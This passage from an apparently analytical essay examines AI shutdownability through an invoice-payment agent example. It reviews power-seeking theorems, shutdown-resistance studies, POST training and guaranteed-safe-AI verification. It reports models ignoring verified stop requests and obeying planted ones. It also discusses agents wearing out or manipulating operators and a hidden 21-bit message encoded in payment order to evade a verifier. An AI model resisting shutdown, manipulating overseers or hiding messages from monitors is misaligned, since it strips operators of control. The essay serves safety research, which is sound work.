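Tests before launch cannot show whether such assumptions hold, because the agent's presence creates the conditions in question. The office could instead increase the workload in stages. At each stage, it could plant payments with known faults, which the bank will refuse, and count how many the operator misses. If she still missed only one fault in ten on average, she would miss four or more out of ten planted faults only about 1.3 percent of the time. Finding planted faults may also keep her attentive, in which case the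 office has to keep planting them for the measurement to remain valid.

Training can turn an accidental effect into a systematic one. If an agent's training score rises with each approved payment, and operators skim long explanations, training will favour long explanations whether or not the agent represents the operator's attention internally.

### Agents that cannot or would not interfere

An agent that has no way to affect A cannot make it false, deliberately or by accident. Holtman points out that this is often easy to arrange for limited systems. For example, a self-driving car can have an emergency switch that its actuators cannot damage or keep people from using. He considers it hard for very capable agents that can build new actuators or take control of existing ones, and he includes any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection in this group.

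To show that the agent can't make A false, engineers can adapt the test for non-well-separated specifications. They give all the agent's possible actions to an opponent whose only aim is to make A false, and check every sequence of moves in a finite model. If the invoice office's relay has its own processor, power supply and wire, the opponent has no move that delays the flag. The result also covers accidents, because it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. But it holds only if the list of moves is complete, and nobody can write such a list for an agent that can run arbitrary code or hire people online. Failed attempts by human testers to break the assumption are weaker evidence, since the agent may try something they didn't.

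The office can't remove the agent's ability to make the assumption about the operator false, because a proposal that couldn't influence her decision would be useless. It can only limit this influence. For example, it could cap the number of proposals per day and show her the supplier's contract and the bank's records next to the agent's own description.

Lack of incentive protects less, because an agent that gains nothing by wearing out its operator may still do so. To show that an agent lacks the incentive, engineers need a diagram without a path through A, evidence that the agent optimises what the diagram shows, and a check for side benefits. Even a 1 percent gain in speed was enough to make an indifferent agent disconnect its button. An experiment can help show what the agent optimises. Langlois and Everitt note that a learning algorithm avoids a supervisor's interventions only if the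 policy it produces depends on them. Engineers can therefore train several copies of an agent under different rates of intervention and compare what they do when nobody intervenes. If the copies behave alike, that is evidence against learned avoidance in the situations they tested.

If the office can't show either that the payment program is unable to make A false or that it has no incentive to, the office can rewrite the contract to make the program responsible for its own effect on A. The program would then also guarantee that it never uses more than half of the network's capacity. The office can see a breach of that limit in a log as it happens, and a late flag no longer excuses the breach.

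## Whether a trained system is the agent in the theorem

An argument about incentives depends on the agent maximising some function. An engineer can read that function in the code of a hand-written planner, but not in a trained neural network. Training makes the network more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward, but the resulting policy need not maximise the reward or any other function.

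A theorem about reward maximisers describes a trained invoice agent only if the agent's choices are consistent enough for some function to rank them. That function must match the one in the theorem, even in situations outside training, and must stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

*The Veto Variable* defines consistency as requiring, among other things, that the agent can rank any two outcomes and that its rankings are not circular. Researchers can measure how well a given function fits an agent's behaviour, but a good fit doesn't show that the function is the agent's own goal. Researchers also have to choose the function in advance, because a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else fits any behaviour and predicts nothing.

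*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a game that could test whether a language model's choices are consistent. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, graded from 0 to 10. If its choices follow a fixed rule that weighs points against shutdown and counts longer shutdowns as worse, it will switch away from 3 at most once as the grade rises. If its choices go back and forth, no such rule describes them.

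### Goals that fit the training record

If the simulator that trained the invoice agent had no stop button, an agent whose goal is to make correct payments would have earned the same reward as one whose goal is to keep making payments. The office couldn't tell from the training record which one it had installed.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) turns this worry into a theorem. The agent has learned some reward function that produces the best behaviour in every training situation and may take any values elsewhere. It then enters a new situation from which it cannot return to any training state. It can shut down, or move on to states that it can visit repeatedly. The proof swaps two rewards:

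1. Suppose the learned function favours shutdown. For example, it gives 6 for shutting down and 1 for each visit to a state that the agent can revisit at every second step. With γ at 0.9, those visits are worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.
2. Swap the two numbers. Shutting down is now worth 1 and the visits about 32, so the agent avoids shutdown.
3. Only rewards in new states have changed, so the swapped function fits the training record just as well.

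With nine states of this kind, each function that favours shutdown has nine swapped counterparts that don't. If all functions that fit the record are equally likely, at most one in ten favours shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake, even if the situation is new to them. He argues that trained models carry lessons over in the same way, so a model that has learned to honour some shutdown requests will probably honour similar ones. This is a good objection to the one-in-ten figure, but it replaces the assumption of equal likelihood with a claim about how training generalises, which only tests on the model in question can support.

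### Shutdown tests on language models

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a notice told the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

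An instruction in the user's prompt to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the prompt added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave the instruction priority over all others. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the finding that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's prompt. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the prompt explained how to let the shutdown happen.

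Without an instruction, the three models behaved as if they were maximising the number of problems solved. One could explain the other results by including obedience in the function being maximised, but the function would then also have to depend on where the instruction appears. If researchers have to revise the function after each experiment, an assessor can't use it to predict what the model will do with the next prompt.

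In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in more varied conditions. They inserted a stop request into recorded work sessions and asked the model to respond. The sessions came from 50 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 conversations between real developers and coding agents in the SWE-chat dataset. They tried six wordings of the request at each of ten points in every session, which gave 63,000 tests across the seven models. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check whether the request carried the operator's digital signature.

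The researchers also ran tests without a signature check, and some in which the stop request was hidden in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. Stopping is the failure in that case, because anyone could have planted the request. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of genuine requests after which the model did not stop:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stops on planted requests (of 32) |
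|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |

How often a model fails to stop depends on the type of request and when in the session it arrives, so no single figure describes a model. Qwen failed to stop after 18.2 percent of plain stop requests on SWE-chat, three times its average there. On Terminal-Bench its failure rate fell from 21.6 percent near the start of a session to 2.9 percent near the end, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 percent. Without a signature check, Gemini usually stopped when asked but also stopped for most planted requests, while Qwen ignored every planted request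 and nearly half of the genuine ones.

Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the failures. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature. In some responses, the agent gave unfinished work as its reason. When Kimi was told that the token budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly.

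Such explanations are weak evidence about goals. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tested a much smaller model, similarly argues that a preference for choosing "keep" over "stop" does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. Monitors shouldn't rely on explanations either. In 77 percent of the non-compliant responses from runs without a signature check, the agent went on working without refusing or asking for a delay.

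### How far test results reach

A single refusal of a verified request disproves the assumption that an agent always stops when its operator asks. Compliant runs can support the assumption only for situations like those in the test. Four of the seven models stopped in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat tests. If the tests were independent, the 3/n rule would put each model's failure rate below 0.1 percent, but they reused the same 50 sessions. If the sessions are the independent units, the result shows only that fewer than about 6 percent of similar sessions would produce a failure under the same tests. It is even weaker evidence of how the models would behave when processing invoices in an office.

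The set-up also limits what Biyani and colleagues can conclude. They tested responses to a shutdown request that had already arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The agents pursued goals from their prompts, so the results don't show what an agent would do for a goal it acquired in training. And a reply that accepts shutdown doesn't establish that a running system would stay off.

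A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimates were 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. Tests built from real conversations are therefore harder to recognise, at least for these two models.

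An assessor can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a theorem whose assumptions concern behaviour. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) considers only the trained policy in deployment, not how training produced it. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition is also about behaviour, so shutdown tests provide direct evidence about it, though no test can provide the certainty it requires.

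### Training an agent to be neutral about when it stops

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to follow a simple pattern of choice called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), in case developers fail to give them the right goals. A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. POST allows preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour alone, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

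Earlier theorems, including the one about agents that press or protect their own button, assume *complete* preferences. When a complete agent lacks a preference between two options, they are exactly tied, so even the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. POST requires a lack of preference that remains after such improvements. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. These choices can't be represented by giving each flavour a single number, so the agent doesn't maximise a single function. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* accepts that its argument doesn't cover such agents.

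With some further conditions, POST implies *neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make one lifespan more likely than another. Suppose an operator may stop the invoice agent after a day or after a month:

| | Score if it runs for a day | Score if it runs for a month | Chance of a month | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 300 | 0.5 | 155 |
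| Disconnect the button | 9 | 299 | 0.9 | 270 |

An agent that maximises its expected score disconnects the button. A neutral agent compares the scores for each lifespan separately. Disconnecting the button gives a lower score for both lifespans, so the neutral agent leaves it connected.

Like an agent with an indifference payment, a neutral agent would still disconnect the shutdown button if that also sped up the work. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore assume that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every lifespan and better for at least one. They also assume that an agent will not give anything up to change the odds between options when it has no preference between them. Doing so would be like deciding by a coin toss and then paying to bias the coin. They consider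 this plausible for capable agents but call their argument somewhat speculative.

To train for POST, they let an agent play the same small grid world many times without remembering earlier rounds. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. In round i, they multiply its reward by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a number below 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times out of four gets 0.81 of the normal reward for choosing it again, and 1.23 times the normal reward for the short run. Because it can't remember what it chose before, it does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as many coins as possible in the time each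 allows.

In an earlier experiment, agents were scored from 0 to 1 on how randomly they chose between two possible lengths of time, and on usefulness, measured as the share of available coins they collected in the time they chose. In the main example, agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99 for randomness and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks and tested them in grid worlds they had not seen. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 to 0.77 for randomness and 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the usefulness of ordinary agents.

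For language models, the first version of the study used Llama-3.2-3B. Training reduced the share of test prompts on which the model chose to influence a human overseer, and so run for longer, from 91 to 47 percent. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger models and 500 test prompts with the same structure as the invoice table. The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so these uncertain ones were new to them:

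| Model | Probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts on which it was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

This supports the prediction that training for POST makes an agent more neutral. But an agent with a 0.23 probability of giving something up to influence its shutdown does not meet the condition that it never does so. The prompts were also multiple-choice questions rather than tasks with real tools. When influencing shutdown improved the score for every lifespan, Qwen tended to choose it, as the theory predicts, but Llama tended to avoid it even then. A reply posted under the paper concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that people can stop every helper an agent creates.

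Thorstad objects that the training reduces performance. If a longer run offers far more coins, a neutral agent in these grid worlds still chooses the short run half the time, and the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. The usefulness score does not measure this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thornley replies that deployed agents rarely choose their lifespan with certainty. A neutral agent would plan for the lifespans it might have, as if it could not change their probabilities. Nobody has yet tested whether such an agent is useful in a realistic job.

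### Competence implies a model of the world

One part of the idealised agent follows from competence alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent performs well enough on a sufficient range of multi-step goals, anyone who can question it can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. The proof uses goals with two alternatives. For example, one could ask the invoice agent to do either of these:

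- open the ledger first, and then have the bank reject at most k of the next 100 payments;
- open the mailbox first, and then have the bank reject more than k of them.

The agent's first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it switches from the mailbox to the ledger when k reaches about 10, the bank rejects about 10 percent of payments.

Let P be the true probability of a transition and n the largest number of steps in the goals. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

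√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 for an event with probability 0.1 and at most 0.0015 for an event with probability 0.0001. The second limit is fifteen times the event's probability, so a capable agent may have learned nothing about a rare fault in its stop line.

The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent observes completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. A permanent "off" state violates the last of these conditions, so the theorem doesn't cover the invoice model as it stands. The theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions of complete observation and non-random choice, but it requires δ to be below one half, and its estimates are less accurate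 for agents that act at random. The theorem's result may still hold when some of its conditions fail. In an experiment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition on δ, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

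This partly supports theorems about planners. It also makes it risky to rely on an agent's ignorance, for example by assuming that a capable agent will never find a way to interfere with its stop line. But the questioner supplies the goals, so the theorem can't show which goal the agent pursues when nobody is questioning it. Richens and colleagues add that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

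### Incentives without guarantees

*The Veto Variable* concludes that theorems about maximisers establish the direction of an incentive but not its size, so they do not predict behaviour. On this view, the invoice arithmetic is a reason to look for disconnected buttons, but it is not evidence that a trained agent will disconnect one.

Thorstad doubts that the theorems even describe the right incentive. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once somebody asks, because the request is evidence of danger or because the agent cares what people want. He is concerned with cases in which continuing would cause a catastrophe. To show that agents would resist shutdown in such cases, one has to assume that they would badly misunderstand what people want, or largely not care, even after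 an emphatic warning. He thinks Schlatter and colleagues' results are too narrow to support this, because they come from one task, in which nobody would be harmed.

Biyani and colleagues' results answer part of this objection. They cover many tasks and show that some models keep working even after verifying a request. But the rates are mostly low, and nothing catastrophic was at stake, so the results don't settle what an agent would do in the cases that concern Thorstad.

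For the invoice office, the theorems are most useful for choosing tests. The office should send stop requests when the agent has most to gain by continuing, such as one payment before the end of a batch, and when the agent could easily disconnect the button. For guarantees, the office would do better to rely on ordinary software, such as the approval gate between the agent and the bank. That software also has to handle work the agent has already set up. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an agent may have delegated tasks or scheduled them for later, and that some programs may start work *because* the agent's regular signal has stopped. If the invoice agent scheduled a batch of payments for two o'clock, stopping the agent at noon doesn't cancel them.

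## Attempts to prove safety relative to a model of the world

An approval gate can block a bad payment without anyone understanding the network that proposed it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to much more capable systems. A powerful AI would act only through a gate that blocks any action without mathematical evidence that it is safe enough, relative to an explicit model of the world. Nobody would need to know what the trained network maximises, but someone would have to describe everything its actions could affect.

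### Three parts

The framework, called *guaranteed safe AI*, consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose the invoice office wants to be sure that the agent never overdraws its bank account:

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | In the invoice office |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Data, expert knowledge and a proposed action | The outcomes the action could have | The balances that are possible tonight if the agent pays these ten invoices |
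| Safety specification | People's judgement of which risks are acceptable | A formal condition on outcomes | The balance never falls below zero |
| Verifier | The action, the model and the specification | A proof, a limit on the probability of a violation, or no approval | A certificate for the ten payments |

If the verifier finds no proof, the payments don't go out. People don't need to understand the proof itself, because a few hundred lines of code can check it.

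Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, the lowest grade is having no model, and the next is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Higher grades include causal models that experts have fully audited and, above those, models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest grade also has no world model, because the proof covers every possible world. That proof still depends on an assumption about what counts as a possible world. Holtman's possible worlds, for example, leave out the agent's own computer.

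### Where the assumptions go

In the transfer formula, the world model is m, and the verifier proves the abstract guarantee Ĝ. The assumption A, which links the model to reality, appears in the definition of a guaranteed safe system as the requirement that the world model cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. The verifier works only with the model, so it can't check whether the model meets this requirement. A certificate can therefore be correct even though the system does not meet the definition.

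The assumptions of the shutdown theorems mostly move to a new place:

| Assumption | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| The agent maximises a known reward | Nowhere: the gate checks actions, whatever produced them |
| The operator stops every harmful payment | The world model, which describes her possible replies |
| The stop signal arrives within a second | The world model |
| Stopping halfway does no damage | The world model, which describes the effects of a stop |
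| The reward measures what people want | The specification |

Removing the first assumption is an improvement, since it was the hardest to establish for a trained network. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because he would still need to be convinced that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

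The framework also assumes that the AI affects the world only in ways the model describes. If the agent may pay ten invoices in any order, it can choose among about 3.6 million orders, all acceptable to the verifier. Through that choice, it could send a hidden 21-bit message to a program that watches the account. Nora Ammann, who worked on the framework, proposes a remedy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier would also require proof that no other acceptable answer exists, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. The office could get most of the benefit by requiring payment in order of invoice number.

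Dalrymple and colleagues use the coupling bound to allow for errors in the model, but the verifier does not supply ε, the chance of an error at each step. Limiting the risk to one in a million over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion error-free trials.

Ammann suggests issuing certificates for short periods and renewing them. Each renewal starts from a fresh observation, which keeps small prediction errors from building up. But if the model omits something that can go wrong at any step, renewing certificates doesn't reduce the office's exposure to it over the whole period, unless a monitor detects the omission in time.

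### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gates. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on ways to provide these guarantees.

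In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning branch. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain on their own many of the abilities a specialised team was meant to develop. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

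ARIA also says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. That round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to release AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA says events have proved this wrong.

Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on verified gates had become less likely. The thesis puts cybersecurity first. It also argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the remaining risk lies there and people have to examine them with care. The plans therefore include tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and run-time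 checks of whether observations still fit the mathematical model, much like the model monitors described earlier.

ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, so the change does not show that modelling the physical world failed. Still, the programme now concentrates on software, where a program's code and the rules of its language supply much of the world model, and where the critics also expect formal methods to work. Subjects without such a ready source can take a lot of effort to model. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, for example, a team on one of the earlier projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

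ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to securing code on millions of Android phones. ARIA requires security proofs under clearly stated assumptions and threat models, which describe what an attacker can do. ARIA's page lists the projects' plans but no finished proofs yet.

Other groups have proved properties of real software. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 kernel, completed the proof that the kernel isolates programs from one another on 64-bit Arm processors, again under a published list of assumptions. In October, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

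### Can a deliberately vague model be enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols and that nobody can model the most worrying threats precisely enough. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with the help of formally checked software. The check covered bugs in the program but did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 percent.

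Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise. It might include only an upper bound, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, and that may be all the proof needs. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and usually also allows for many things that can't.

Suppose the office's account holds 10,000 euros. On a typical day customers pay in 2,000 and direct debits take out 1,000, so a model that predicts typical days would let the agent spend 11,000. A cautious model might allow for receipts between 0 and 5,000 and debits between 0 and 3,000. The verifier has to consider the worst combination, so it approves at most 7,000. This limit is lower, but it is safe without any forecast, as long as debits never exceed 3,000. A model that allowed debits of any size would not need that assumption, but the verifier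 could not approve any spending.

Ammann's answer therefore rebuts both the demand for precision and Dickson's complaint that nobody could collect complete data about the starting conditions. But it doesn't show that the limits are right. Somebody has to know why debits can't exceed 3,000 (the bank might refuse larger ones, for example).

A person's behaviour is harder to bound than the state of a bank account. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list the actions a person might take, without assigning them probabilities, and that the specification hold whichever action the person takes. If the model allows the operator to approve or reject any payment, the verifier can still prove that no payment leaves without her approval. It can't prove that no harmful payment leaves, because in the model she might approve one. To prove that, the office has to restore the assumption that she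 recognises harmful payments.

The sharpest disagreement is about machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Ammann answers that a guarantee only requires modelling a tiny patch of cell surface, to check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proofs of this kind are far beyond current biology.

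Even if the check becomes feasible, it covers a narrower range of harms. Dickson notes that DNA could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a human cell, and a virus that kills wheat would pass the test too. Ammann has made the world model manageable by requiring less in the specification, so assessors have to examine whatever she left out. This can be worthwhile, because a short specification is easier to examine than a simulated body.

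Supporters have a better case for components that people can specify exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues list login systems that nobody can enter without the right credentials, and AI hardware with a time limit or a remote kill switch. A proof about a kill switch would be directly useful for shutdown. It would show that the switch stops this hardware, but it wouldn't rule out copies of the agent running elsewhere.

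Ammann herself says the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or anything that depends on individuals' choices. A critic commenting under her reply objects that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. The objection is fair when advocates present a guarantee about a closed domain as an answer to the dangers of general AI. Ammann does connect the two by arguing that securing power stations and networks would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, but that argument is about resilience and doesn't prove that the AI is safe.

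The same critic says that run-time monitoring would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. This is true only of an unconditional guarantee. If the guarantee is conditional, a monitor is the natural way to check the condition. Dickson reads the advocates as promising failure rates of zero, and Martinez Suñe, who now works at ARIA, replies that the specification may permit a stated probability of harm.

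Dalrymple and colleagues also make two general arguments against the claim that the world is too complex to model. They first argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan that works, whereas the verifier needs one that covers every plan it might approve. People may also be unable to audit the AI's own model. Their second argument is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are true, or that a method with fewer of them, such as cutting the power, wouldn't do better.

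Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the system they are using. A customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot check this directly. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which help, but the safety argument then also relies on assumptions about the hardware. Her 2026 thesis still lists this as an open problem.

### What cheaper proofs change

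The main reason to let AI write proofs, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), is that a language model may invent nonsense, but a small proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. Ammann reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that, on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 percent of tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. Anthropic's 123 libraries show that such work now reaches software in use.

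No checker can determine whether a specification is strong enough. Ammann describes a project in which AI rewrote the compression library zlib and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also has this property, so the property alone doesn't establish that the new library compresses anything. Such gaps matter more when an AI searches hard for a way to satisfy the specification, as with the coding agent that regenerated benchmark values.

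For the office, suppose the chance of an error in the proof is one in a million and the chance that direct debits can exceed 3,000 euros is one in 50. Better proof software can remove only the first risk. Dickson made this point when he granted that AI would help with theorem proving but expected it to help little with models and specifications before superintelligence.

That forecast looks too pessimistic, because making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to look for faulty assumptions. When Holtman failed to complete a proof without a certain condition, he discovered that an agent could sabotage his design. If each attempt takes almost no effort, an assessor can do this systematically. For a proof with twelve assumptions, a program can drop each in turn, or try all 4,096 combinations, and report which assumptions the result needs. It can also repeat the proof after every software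 update and check which components the proof covers.

All these attempts rely on the model, so if the office's model leaves out bank fees, a failed proof won't reveal the omission. A language model may also help find such omissions by reading the bank's contract, last year's statements and the payment code, and listing everything that changes the balance. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to generate cases on which two candidate versions of a specification disagree.

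The office could estimate how well this works by deleting 20 known items from its model and counting how many the AI restores. This would probably overestimate how well the AI finds items that nobody has thought of, since people already knew all 20. Ammann also warns against handing all of the modelling to AI, because a mistaken or deceptive system could leave out what matters. She wants AI to assist experts, and people to be able to audit the finished model.

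### World models that an agent learns

Nobody can write a complete model of a busy warehouse by hand, and the warehouse keeps changing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn a model that a verifier can analyse, and keep measuring how far that model differs from reality. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't present a finished system.

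In its example, a robot must deliver packages without hitting anyone. It has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that sometimes cross it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified, whatever the model predicts.

One way to do this is to keep every model consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it is better under all of them. If the robot has used the shortcut 20 times without meeting a forklift, the true chance of meeting one could still be about 14 percent per trip, at 95 percent confidence. A verifier that must allow for this risk will reject the shortcut. The robot would need about 3,000 trips without a forklift, under the same traffic conditions, to lower that upper limit to one in 1,000.

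A set of models handles ignorance better than a single confident prediction, but only if the set includes a model close to the truth. Suppose every model treats forklift traffic as independent of the robot, but drivers start using the shortcut because the robot has slowed the main corridor. All the models are then wrong in the same way, like Carey's agent, whose uncertainty did not extend to its own faulty formula. Delgrange adds that current estimates of model error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds once the agent changes its behaviour.

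For new situations, Delgrange proposes a loop:

1. The robot finds a corridor blocked, and a language model revises the task description.
2. The language model writes a small program that describes how the area now seems to work.
3. A model checker compares this program with the specification and reports any counterexample.
4. The language model corrects the program, and the robot uses it to plan.
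5. The robot acts, gathers new observations and begins again.

The model checker in the third step can detect that the program permits a collision, but not that the program leaves out the forklifts. Only the fifth step might reveal that omission, and by then the robot is already in the corridor. The robot therefore needs a safeguard that does not depend on the new program, either a speed limit or a sensor that stops it in time.
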